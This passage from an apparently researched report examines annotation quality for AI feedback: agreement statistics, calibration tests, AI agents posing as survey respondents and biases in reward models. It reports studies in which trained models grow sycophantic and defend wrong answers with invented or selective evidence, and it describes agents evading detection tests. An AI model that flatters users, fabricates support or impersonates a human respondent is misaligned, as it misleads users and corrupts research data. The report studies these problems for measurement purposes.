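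In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried to find out how often this happens. They chose five tests that commercial AI agents usually failed and people who took the survey in person rarely did. One looked for unnatural typing, and another included instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Among the people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% to 41%.

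A study funded by Prolific found much less, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detector.

| Study | Platform | What it counted | Share |
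|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | Summaries that a classifier labelled AI-written | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Estimated AI use for summaries, with no rule against it | 28–35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific | Respondents who failed a test for AI agents | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MTurk | Respondents who failed a test for AI agents | 41% |
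| Prolific-funded study, in Retraction Watch | 12 companies | Responses flagged by Prolific's detector | Under 1% |
| Prolific-funded study, in Retraction Watch | MTurk | Responses flagged by Prolific's detector | About 16% |

The table's figures for AI use on Prolific, about a third in the earlier studies and 6% in the study by Zhang and colleagues, measure different things, so they don't show that AI use fell. The earlier studies looked for any AI-written text, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked for agents that take over the whole survey, and they warn that their tests may miss people who only get help with their answers. That kind of help is harder to count. In a pilot study on Prolific, reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question,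 but this doesn't prove that they used a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. That share could be high even if few workers used AI, because it includes every researcher who noticed any such response.

The differences between platforms are probably real, since both recent studies found MTurk far worse than the others. The Prolific-funded study recruited people with high approval ratings from earlier work, but at MTurk those ratings evidently did not keep suspect responses out. The person who earned the ratings may also not be the one doing the work. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher, Litman, found Facebook posts in which people were buying and selling MTurk worker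 identities.

None of these studies counted annotators who compare chatbot answers for an AI laboratory, and their incentives may be quite different. Zhang and colleagues are reassured by how expensive it is to evade their tests. The only agent that evaded every test was built by someone who knew them all, and it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid a dollar. But International Business Times mentions pay of more than $50 an hour for some assignments rating ChatGPT. At $50 an hour, 22.5 minutes of work earns $18.75, which would leave a profit of about $12.50. However, a well-paid contractor also has more to lose by being caught.

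### Why a chatbot's correct answers don't show that the person understands

An organiser might not mind whether annotators use AI if the answers are right. Veselovsky and colleagues found that AI-written summaries were better than human ones in one respect, preserving 40% of the abstract's essential keywords compared with 31%. They also warn against treating all AI use as cheating, since some employers may welcome it.

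The organiser of a calibration test, though, wants to know whether annotators understand the criteria as well as whether their answers are good. A pass is evidence of understanding only to the extent that people who understand the criteria pass more often than people who don't, and a good chatbot removes that difference. *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses* (Aung, 2026) makes the equivalent point about health surveys, which assume that an answer reflects the respondent's own knowledge even though respondents can now generate accurate answers with AI.

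Suppose that 100 people apply and half of them understand the criteria. Without help, 90% of those who understand the criteria pass, as do 20% of those who don't. On average, 55 people pass, and 45 of them (82%) understand the criteria. If 15 people from each group instead submit a chatbot's verdicts, which pass 90% of the time, more people pass, but only 69% of them understand the criteria. If all 100 use the chatbot, the share is 50%, the same as if the organiser admitted applicants at random.

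An annotator who relies on a chatbot without understanding the criteria can't tell when it is wrong. Gold items tend to be cases where the organiser's experts could agree on an answer, and a chatbot may handle those well. The ordinary work includes stranger cases. Developers could buy a chatbot's verdicts directly for less money, but they pay for human judgement partly to catch the mistakes that models make on those cases. If several annotators consult the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote won't remove them.

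Not every use of AI has this effect. Rilla and colleagues describe a range of uses, from translating or polishing text to handing over an entire task. An annotator who reads two answers, chooses one and has a chatbot correct the grammar of the critique has still made the judgement. OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to use even Grammarly or AI translation for their work, according to the documents that Cox obtained. A rule this strict is easier to enforce, because nobody can tell from polished prose whether the annotator or a chatbot made the choice, but it may exclude some good judges who write English badly.

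### Careful workers and missing figures

Many annotators evidently care about doing the work accurately. One GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had become skilled at judging a model's accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed it until her tasks changed without warning. When Google stopped its raters from skipping unfamiliar subjects, one objected that skipping was meant to increase accuracy by passing the task to someone better suited to it. Even in the 2023 Prolific experiment, which did not forbid AI, most workers seem to have written their own summaries.

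Suppliers have their own reasons to prevent gaming, since a developer that discovers it has paid for a chatbot's opinions may take its business elsewhere. Mercor's ban and the reviewers on OpenAI's projects are serious measures if people do lose their jobs. But a company that enforces a rule is rarely the best source on how well the rule works.

There seems to be no public estimate of how many annotators at the laboratories' suppliers game their tests, and the industry's structure makes one hard to produce. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, cites a count of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, with at least 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Many workers have signed non-disclosure agreements, and a supplier has little to gain by publishing an unflattering figure. The number of people removed is not a reliable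 measure either, because it can rise when more people cheat or when reviewers catch more of them. A supplier could get a better estimate by retesting a random sample of its annotators under supervision, on new items of the same difficulty, and seeing how many still pass.

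## What does agreement between annotators prove?

High agreement shows that annotators are responding to the same thing, but not that they are applying the criteria. They could equally be responding to the length of the answers or a supervisor's known tastes. Low agreement is easier to interpret. If two people often disagree on questions that have only one right answer, at least one of them is often wrong.

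### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Artstein and Poesio's survey of such measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), gives the example of two people who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both label the same 20 as statements and the same 50 as requests, so they agree on 70%.

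Some of this agreement would occur even if neither person had read the utterances. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by comparing the observed agreement, *A*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *A*ₑ:

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

*A*ₑ is the sum, across all labels, of the rate at which one annotator uses a label times the rate at which the other uses it. In the example, one annotator chose "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%, so *A*ₑ is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

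Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators on a safety task each independently label a random 95% of answers "harmless". They will agree on 90.5% of the answers on average (0.95² + 0.05²). At those rates, an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance, even though it sounds excellent.

Basic kappa compares two annotators and treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some answers are missing, and can give more weight to larger disagreements:

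α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset, regardless of item. On a numerical scale, disagreement is usually the squared difference, so the disagreement between 1 and 5 is 16 times that between 4 and 5.

The choice of weights can change the result considerably. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes five people who judged how competitive 40 newspaper articles made a political candidate look, on a four-step scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation treated the steps as ordered, but only 0.48 when it treated them as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were a single step apart. The higher figure had a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81 because the articles were a sample.

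Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa as a measure of reliability because, for a given percent agreement, two annotators who use the labels at different rates can get a higher kappa than two who use them at the same rate. Artstein and Poesio think this is less of a paradox than it sounds. The effect is small in their example of 100 utterances, where kappa is 0.35 and a coefficient that pools the two annotators' rates is 0.34.

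With any coefficient, chance correction removes only the agreement expected from annotators who ignore the item, so it doesn't remove agreement between annotators who look at the item but respond to the wrong feature.

### Perfect agreement with 70% accuracy

In the earlier example, the guideline says to prefer the more accurate answer, and the longer answer is more accurate in 70% of pairs. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer always agree. Two careful annotators, each right 85% of the time, are both right on 72.25% of pairs and both wrong on 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%. The correct answer appears in each position half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 50%.

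| Annotators | Agreement between two | Kappa | Accuracy of each | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 1.00 | 70% | 70% |
| Careful | 74.5% | 0.49 | 85% | 94% |

Taking a majority vote helps correct the careful annotators' mistakes because they seldom make the same one. It doesn't correct the mistakes the other annotators make by using the same rule, and adding a hundred more people who use that rule wouldn't either.

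*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) describes a common rule of thumb in language research: a kappa of 0.8 guarantees good data, 0.67 to 0.8 is tolerable, and anything lower is suspect. An organiser who followed this rule would reject the careful annotators and keep the ones who looked only at length.

A mixed team could be worse for the careful annotator. A careful annotator and one who always picks the longer answer agree on only 64% of pairs. If a team has one careful annotator and two who pick the longer answer, the careful one will have the lowest agreement. The other two will win every vote, so the majority will be right 70% of the time. An organiser who dismisses the person with the lowest agreement will lose the best judge, and one who pays for agreement may persuade that judge to pick the longer answer too.

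If two annotators agree on a fraction *A*ₒ of pairs, their average accuracy cannot be higher than (1 + *A*ₒ) / 2, because at most one of them is right when they disagree. At 60% agreement, the limit is 80%. But high agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since two people who always agree could always be wrong.

If annotators make their mistakes independently, agreement becomes much more informative. Suppose two annotators have the same accuracy *a*, which is better than chance and doesn't vary from pair to pair. On pairs like those in the example,

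κ = (2*a* − 1)²

For careful annotators this gives (1.7 − 1)² = 0.49, as in the table. A kappa of 0.8 would imply that each annotator is right about 95% of the time. But for the two who always choose the longer answer, the formula gives an accuracy of 100%, when the true figure is 70%. Kappa alone can't show whether mistakes are independent, so an organiser needs another reason to believe they are.

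### Workers selected for agreement

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who would agree with one another when evaluating summaries of news articles, and then compared them with experts. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Two hundred took the qualification test.

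The test first explained six criteria, such as whether everything in the summary also appears in the article, with good and bad examples of each. Applicants restated the instructions in their own words and then judged three summaries on all six. The researchers compared these judgements with their own. Sixty-two applicants failed an attention check and another 112 made more than one mistake, which left 26.

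In the second stage, the 26 workers could score summaries of ten more articles, four per article, from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the most important information. This took about an hour, and the 12 who finished joined a permanent list of approved workers. Since workers only had to finish, the stage tested stamina more than judgement. One of the 12 submitted most of the tasks in less time than people usually need to read the article.

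The 12 workers reached an alpha of 0.40 on this task, while three researchers who specialised in computer-generated text reached only 0.20. The workers' higher agreement probably doesn't mean that they understood summaries better than the specialists did.

In a new task, workers then compared a reference summary with four others and scored, from 1 to 5, how much of the information in one was also in the other. Eight of the 12 selected workers finished all 30 sets, with an alpha of 0.534. The 276 workers who had not gone through the selection reached 0.080. Eight people from CloudResearch, a service that recruits vetted participants, reached 0.513. Careful selection seems to have raised agreement greatly.

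It's much less clear whether it also raised accuracy. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 questions from this task and compared the selected workers' median scores with the experts'. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two groups rank items, was near zero, at 0.03. But its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers may have ranked the items in largely the opposite order to the experts, in an unrelated order, or in a fairly similar one.

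Zhang and colleagues rightly say that the interval is too wide to support a conclusion. They don't explain why it is also surprisingly wide for 50 items, when the usual formula would give about −0.25 to 0.31. Unlike that narrower interval, the published one doesn't rule out a strong match with the experts, so the study can't show that the selected workers were bad judges. It does show that an organiser can reach a respectable alpha and still have little idea whether the scores are right.

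The experts' alpha was 0.52, about the same as the selected workers', and inconsistent expert scores would weaken anyone's correlation with them. But GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correlated with the same expert scores at 0.83 (interval 0.41 to 0.96), so noise in those scores can't easily explain a correlation near zero.

In one of the 50 questions, the reference summary remarked on how rare it is for a chief executive to avoid the press, and the other summary read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight". Annotators scored how much of the second summary's information the reference also contained. The experts' median score was 1 (almost none), while the median was 5 (all of it) among both the selected workers and the CloudResearch workers. The two worker groups' scores also correlated significantly over the whole sample. The workers may have misread this question in the same way or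 shared some rule of thumb, but one item isn't enough to determine which.

### Annotators trained to agree

Organisers can also raise agreement by training the annotators they already have. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) recruited 20 graduate-level annotators to score AI-generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. They rated each video from 1 to 5 on physical plausibility and, separately, on how well it carried out the instruction. They first completed four practice rounds, each based on 100 videos. Reviewers compared the annotators' scores with the written rubric and gave feedback on disagreements.

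| Comparison between pairs of annotators | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score | 32.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Were within one point | 76.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 92.1% |
| Average difference in points | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Ma and colleagues take these figures as a sign that annotators were applying the rubric more tightly. That is plausible, because the reviewers were using the rubric to correct them. But the figures compare annotators only with one another, and would also have improved if everyone had learned the reviewers' personal habits or if the last set of videos had been easier to judge.

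Agreement could also have risen because annotators started to avoid the ends of the scale. Two people who choose at random among 2, 3 and 4 will give the same score 33% of the time and be within one point of each other 78% of the time, which is close to how often the annotators agreed in the first round. By the fourth round they agreed much more often than that, and the scores in the finished benchmark cover the full scale, so this probably isn't the main explanation. Still, Ma and colleagues could have tested their interpretation directly by comparing each round's scores with reference scores.

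For the benchmark itself, a second annotator reviewed every item and an expert settled the final score, so the scores did not depend on agreement alone. This process gives a better reason to trust them than the rise from 32.8% to 52.9%, provided that the expert applied the rubric correctly.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers who classify texts have long distinguished reliability, or consistency, from validity, which means that a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Hayes and Krippendorff divide reliability into stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Roughly, stability means that the same person gives the same answer again, reproducibility means that different people give the same answer, and accuracy means that the answers match a known standard. Agreement between annotators measures reproducibility, while gold items measure accuracy, if their reference answers are right.

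Artstein and Poesio call reliability a prerequisite for showing validity. If annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labels don't suit the material. (When two answers are both defensible, the problem is that the labels allow only one.) But they add, following Krippendorff, that good agreement "cannot ensure validity", because two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

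They are less cautious about what agreement shows about annotators' understanding. They write that consistently similar results let us infer that annotators have "internalized a similar understanding of the annotation guidelines". That follows only if the guidelines are the main thing the annotators have in common. Two people who both choose longer answers can agree without having read the guidelines. An organiser could check this by giving the same items to people who haven't seen the guidelines. If they agreed with one another just as often, the guidelines would probably not be the reason for the annotators' agreement.

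People have long confused agreement with accuracy. Craggs and Wood (2005) cite a 1997 manual for labelling telephone conversations in which kappa is used to "assess labelling accuracy". Between two ordinary annotators, kappa measures only how far they agree. It can measure accuracy when one of the two sets of labels is a trusted reference, as in the value-dilemma benchmark where candidates had to reach 0.75 against gold labels.

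Essay scoring had the same problem. In holistic scoring, raters read an essay quickly and give it one overall mark. In 1984, the writing researcher Davida Charney questioned whether agreement between these raters reflected writing quality. Raters who have to be quick and consistent may settle on obvious features, such as length or handwriting. Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, describes the related objection that raters read so hastily that their first impression decides the mark. High agreement doesn't refute either objection, though neither proves that raters ignored content.

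Hayes and Krippendorff set conditions that agreement must meet to count even as evidence of reliability. Annotators must follow the same instructions and work separately on a roughly random sample of the material, and similar annotators must be available elsewhere. If annotators discuss an item before recording their answers, the organiser therefore learns little from how well those answers match. Keeping annotators apart prevents copying, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because two people who have never met can both overrate an answer because it is long.

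### Why shared errors do more damage than random ones

When data will train a model, the kind of error annotators make can matter more than how much they agree. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with a simulation, where they knew the correct labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature that helped to predict which of five labels was correct, and then corrupted the labels to imitate annotators' mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

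When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the annotators' own. The mistakes had no pattern to learn, so the network often predicted the right label where an annotator had chosen the wrong one. This was true even at very low values of kappa, though stronger agreement still helped.

When the annotators overused one label, however, the network learned to overuse it too at lower values of kappa. It then matched the annotators' mistakes in the test data, which made its measured accuracy higher than its real accuracy. This happened at values of kappa that researchers usually tolerate when the feature was a moderate or strong guide to the correct label, and it could happen even above 0.8 when the feature was a weak guide.

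The same thing can happen with a reward model. Suppose one learns from the careful annotators in the running example and another from those who always pick the longer answer. Suppose also that each has enough data to learn perfectly the rule that best predicts its annotators' choices.

| Reward model trained on | Matches the same annotators' choices on new pairs | Identifies the more accurate answer |
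|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators | 85% | 100% |
| Annotators who always pick the longer answer | 100% | 70% |

A developer who tested each model only on new choices by its own annotators would prefer the worse one.

Most teams will be mixed. Suppose two thirds of the choices come from careful annotators and a third from people who always pick the longer answer. The more accurate answer then wins 90% of the time when it is longer, but only about 57% when it is shorter. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits these figures by giving an answer about 1.23 points for being more accurate and 0.96 for being longer. If two answers are equally accurate, it predicts the longer one will win 72% of the time. Collecting more choices from the same mix of people would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the reward for length.

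If the remaining third guessed at random instead, the more accurate answer would win about 73% of the time, whichever answer was longer. The reward model would give no points for length, and fewer for accuracy because the choices would be less consistent. Training a chatbot against it would not encourage padded answers.

Reidsma and Carletta therefore advise researchers to look for patterns in annotators' disagreements. They suggest, for example, taking only the items on which two people disagree and checking whether their labels are still related. This doesn't work when annotators choose between two answers, because people who disagree always give opposite verdicts. An organiser can instead check whether one of them keeps choosing the longer answer. In the running example, a careful annotator and a shortcut user disagree on about 360 of 1,000 pairs, and the shortcut user picks the longer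 answer in every one. But two shortcut users never disagree, so the organiser would have nothing to examine.

### Length, tone and flattery in reward models

Real annotators don't favour length as strongly as those in the example. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that chosen answers were consistently but only modestly longer than rejected ones, and slightly more joyful or affectionate in tone. Length, sentiment and politeness each had little influence on their own. A friendlier answer may also sometimes be the better one.

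Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), found that training on human feedback greatly amplified a slight tendency towards longer answers in the preference data. This makes sense because a chatbot can lengthen every answer far more easily than it can become better informed. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not they are helpful, and some also give higher scores to answers with exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

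The evidence on sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, is more worrying. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models favoured agreement with a user who had suggested a wrong answer. All five showed a statistically significant tendency to do so, though four newer models did much better than an older one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how annotators can make a chatbot more sycophantic. If they tend to prefer answers that affirm the user's view, the reward that best fits their choices will also favour those answers, and training can then make the chatbot give more of them. The paper derives this for unlimited data and a reward model that can fit it perfectly, so neither more data nor a larger model would remove the problem.

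A reward model can easily pick up a flattering phrase from its training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." at the start of some answers in a training set. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model then generally did worse on natural examples than the two more robust designs they tested, particularly when many answers contained the phrase. Because the researchers planted this pattern, the experiment doesn't show how often annotators supply one.

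It's harder to say how much of the bias in commercial reward models comes from annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that a reward model can favour padding and jargon that people slightly dislike, so some of the bias may arise in training. But human judgement is clearly vulnerable. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites work by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or selective. People approved of the models' answers more often, although these were hardly more likely to be correct.

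*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several surface features at once, so penalising only length may shift training towards another feature. A blanket penalty on length can also remove useful information. Rubrics don't necessarily solve the problem, since most of their criteria usually reward an answer for including something. In one study the paper cites, such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of them.

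A written rule against sycophancy may not be enough either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The judge was an AI model, so people might have followed the rule better. Ordinary preference labels alone would not have shown the researchers what to correct, but their reward model had a separate weight for sycophancy. When they penalised sycophancy, the chatbots they trained became less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

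## Does passing a calibration test predict later accuracy?

Annotators who do better on a calibration test tend to be more accurate afterwards, but a short test is a poor guide to how much more accurate they will be. The most direct evidence comes from essay scoring, where annotators are called raters. Testing organisations require raters to pass a test much like those used in AI feedback work, then compare some of the raters' later scores with experts' scores.

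### Ten essays or 75

*An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011) is a study for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. In the study, 45 raters scored 75 essays as a calibration test and then 100 more as a stand-in for ordinary work. All the essays answered a retired GRE question and already had vetted scores.

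Raters who were more accurate on the first set tended to be more accurate on the second. Longer tests were more reliable and correlated more strongly with later accuracy, although even a ten-essay test correlated reasonably well. A ten-essay test gave the same pass or fail result as the 75-essay test 87% of the time.

The 87% figure measures how often a short test gives the same verdict as a long one, not how often it correctly predicts a rater's later work. It also depends on how many people pass. If 87% of raters would pass the long test, admitting everyone without looking at their scores would match its verdicts equally often.

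Ricker-Pedley also tried a stricter rule that failed anyone who gave a discrepant score, meaning one far from the correct score. This rule correlated better with later accuracy, but it was much worse at classifying raters on short tests, perhaps partly because such errors are rare. A rater who makes one in every 50 essays has an 82% chance of scoring ten essays without one, but only a 22% chance of scoring 75 without one.

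Ricker-Pedley concluded that calibration was useful for screening raters, but called for research under less controlled conditions.

### Raters at work

Palermo (2022), in *Rater Characteristics, Response Content, and Scoring Contexts*, studied raters doing their normal job. Palermo works for Measurement Incorporated, an American company that scores tests, and used its records from school English tests in 2017. The raters scored short written answers from 0 to 2. (The study left out full-length essays.)

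To qualify, a rater had to match the experts' scores on at least 70% of the answers in either of two sets of ten. A rater who gave a 0 where the experts gave a 2, or the reverse, failed that set outright. During the main work, 5% of the answers were hidden gold items. The 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to these hidden answers, or about 485 each. On average, their scores were about 0.16 points away from the experts' scores, equivalent to roughly a one-point error in every six or seven answers.

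Raters with better qualification scores were only slightly more accurate at work. If the qualification score perfectly measured lasting accuracy, a rater who scored ten percentage points higher would make ten fewer errors per 100 answers at work, reducing the average error by at least 0.1 points. The actual reduction was at most about 0.01 points, which is at most about a tenth of the expected reduction.

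A badly wrong score during qualification was a clearer warning of later inaccuracy. Raters who gave one but got in by passing their other set were later off by an average of 0.02 points more per answer than colleagues with similar qualification accuracy (95% credible interval: 0.013 to 0.028). That is about two extra one-point errors per 100 answers, on top of the usual 16. Palermo suggests that such a score may mean a rater understands the criteria less well than others, even if the rest of the test went well. The effect is modest, but scoring experience, education and a current teaching job had no effect.

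Palermo also estimated where the variation in error came from. Differences between raters accounted for about 3% of it and differences between the answers for 22%, while 71% remained unexplained. These percentages describe single scores, which depend heavily on chance and on how hard the answer is to judge. The choice of rater matters more over many scores, because chance averages out and lasting differences between raters add up. The variance between raters was 0.004, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06 points. Over 1,000 answers, a rater one standard deviation better than average would accumulate about 100 points of error, and one equally far below average about 225. The qualification test predicted little of this difference between raters.

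### How selection weakens the correlation

Palermo's data include only people who qualified, which makes it harder to see what the test achieved. Without the lowest scorers, the remaining test scores are closer together, so they correlate less with anything else.

Quantargo's *range.correction*, a guide to a statistical function, gives a standard formula for estimating the correlation among all applicants, *R*, from the correlation among those admitted, *r*:

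*R* = (*r* × *S*/*s*) / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *S*²/*s*²)

Here *S* is the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants, and *s* is the standard deviation among those admitted. If scores follow a normal distribution and the better half of applicants pass, *s* is about 60% of *S*, so *S*/*s* is about 1.66. If the test correlates at 0.33 with later accuracy among those admitted, the formula gives a correlation of 0.50 for all applicants. An organiser who looked only at current annotators would underestimate how well the test predicts later accuracy.

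Selection doesn't explain everything Palermo found, though. In the simple model behind this formula, selection weakens the correlation but doesn't change how much later error falls for each extra point on the test, and Palermo found only a tiny fall. The fall may be steeper below the pass mark, where Palermo had no data. Supervisors also used the hidden answers to find struggling raters and give them feedback, which may have helped weak qualifiers catch up. Some of the strong qualifiers had probably just been lucky on the test.

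A comparison with unscreened workers avoids the problem of missing applicants. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, using pictures of cattle on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the easy task, workers said whether a balloon-like membrane, a sign of birth, was visible behind a cow. In the hard task, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose among four further categories. To pass, workers had to label at least eight of ten pictures correctly in the easy test and five of seven in the hard one. Three workers labelled each picture in the main work, and the researchers combined their answers, giving more weight to better workers.

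| Workers admitted | Accuracy on the easy task | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |
| Held Amazon's "Masters" badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |

Groups that had passed a test did better than unscreened workers on both tasks, and the gain was larger on the hard one. The evidence is fairly weak, because each screened group had only 16 to 26 workers, so a few very good workers could have raised a group's result. People who take a test and then come back for the main job may also be more motivated than those who don't.

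The hard test predicted accuracy best on both tasks, even though the easy test matched the easy task exactly. Morinaga and colleagues suspect that such tests partly measure general qualities such as diligence. If so, a pass can predict better work without showing that the annotator understands the particular criteria. That may be enough for an organiser who wants careful workers, but it isn't enough for one who needs to know whether annotators can tell an accurate answer from a confident one.

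### When luck is enough

Someone who guesses every answer has a 17% chance of passing a calibration test with ten items, two possible answers per item and a pass mark of seven. Guessing can produce 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 120 have exactly seven right, 45 have eight, ten have nine and one has all ten, so 176 patterns pass. With a second attempt on new items, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.83², or 31%.

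Few applicants guess on every item, so the table shows the chance that people of different ability will pass a ten-item test and a 50-item test, each with a pass mark of 70%.

| Chance of being right on each item | Ten items, one attempt | Ten items, two attempts | 50 items, one attempt | 50 items, two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 17% | 31% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 38% | 62% | 10% | 18% |
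| 70% | 65% | 88% | 57% | 81% |
| 85% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An annotator who is right only 60% of the time is more likely than not to pass a ten-item test if they can take it twice. A second attempt helps good annotators who had a bad day, but very few of them need it, so it mostly helps people who are below the standard.

The rule at Measurement Incorporated was harder on guessers than this. With three possible scores, a person who chose at random would match seven or more of ten answers only 2% of the time, or 4% with two sets, and the ban on badly wrong scores would lower that further. A rater who gave every answer a 1 could never break the ban, but would pass only if at least seven of the ten answers deserved a 1. The table is more accurate for a half-competent rater. Someone who matches the experts 60% of the time and never misses by more than a point has the same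 38% or 62% chance of passing. The calculation assumes that every answer is equally difficult and that the second attempt is independent of the first, but real answers vary a lot in difficulty and a rater may learn something between attempts.

Longer tests considerably reduce the role of luck, and a guesser has almost no chance of passing one with 50 items. But a person whose accuracy is exactly at the pass mark still passes or fails by luck, however long the test is. Longer tests also don't show why someone's answers are correct. In the running example, an annotator who always picks the longer answer has the same chance of passing as one who reads both answers and gets 70% right by judgement.

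In *Rater Certification Tests*, Attali (2019) argues that we should expect these tests to have fairly low reliability because of how organisations use them, and reports data that support this. A test's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between the people who take it. Palermo attributes the low reliability largely to the tests' length, since many qualification tests have no more than two sets of ten.

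Palermo's figures give a rough estimate of a calibration test's reliability. The variance between raters was 0.004, and the unexplained variance of a single score was 0.100. Averaging over ten answers reduces the unexplained variance to 0.010. If all raters scored the same ten answers, lasting differences between them would then account for 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.010), or 29%, of the variation in their average error. With 75 answers, the share would be 75%. These figures apply to raters who had already qualified. The same test would be more reliable for a more mixed group of applicants, because the lasting differences between them would be larger.

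The problem is worse in classroom observation, where raters watch videos of lessons and score the teaching. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* reanalyses data from the American Measures of Effective Teaching project. Lasting differences between raters explained less than 10% of the variation in error, and much of the rest came from raters scoring the same video differently the second time. Raters in this field typically have to score four or five videos to be certified, but the paper estimates that it often takes more than 20 to establish with confidence that a rater can tell better teaching from worse within the usual range. It concludes that certification probably admits many people who can't. Lessons are long and complicated, so this number may not hold for chatbot answers, but comparing two long research reports might be just as hard.

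Organisers also have to decide what level of accuracy is enough. White (2018), in *Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments*, complains that organisers have concentrated on measuring raters against a standard and neglected to define the standard. A pass mark of 70% may sound reasonable without being based on how many errors the final scores can tolerate.

Hidden gold items are a practical solution to the shortage of test items. The raters in Palermo's study had to score only 10 or 20 answers to qualify, but each then scored hundreds of hidden gold items. An organiser who uses the entry test as a first filter and keeps measuring raters' accuracy will know far more after a few weeks than any short test could show.

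### How long calibration lasts

Even a sound calibration result may become outdated. Attali notes that many scoring programmes require raters to pass a calibration test before every shift. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied whether ETS needed to test raters this often. They had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. The effect of calibrating on the first day seemed to last for at least three days of scoring, and they concluded that testing less often was unlikely to reduce accuracy. However, the mix of good and bad essays may have differed from ordinary work, and the results seemed to depend partly on the type of essay question. Newcomers may also forget faster than experienced raters.

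Breaks seem to hurt accuracy more than consecutive days of work do. In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found that GRE raters were less accurate in their ordinary scoring the more days had passed since they last scored. So it would make sense to retest people when they return from a break instead of every morning.

For AI annotators, changes to the guidelines, which can come in quick succession, may matter more than forgetting.

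### How far this carries over to AI feedback

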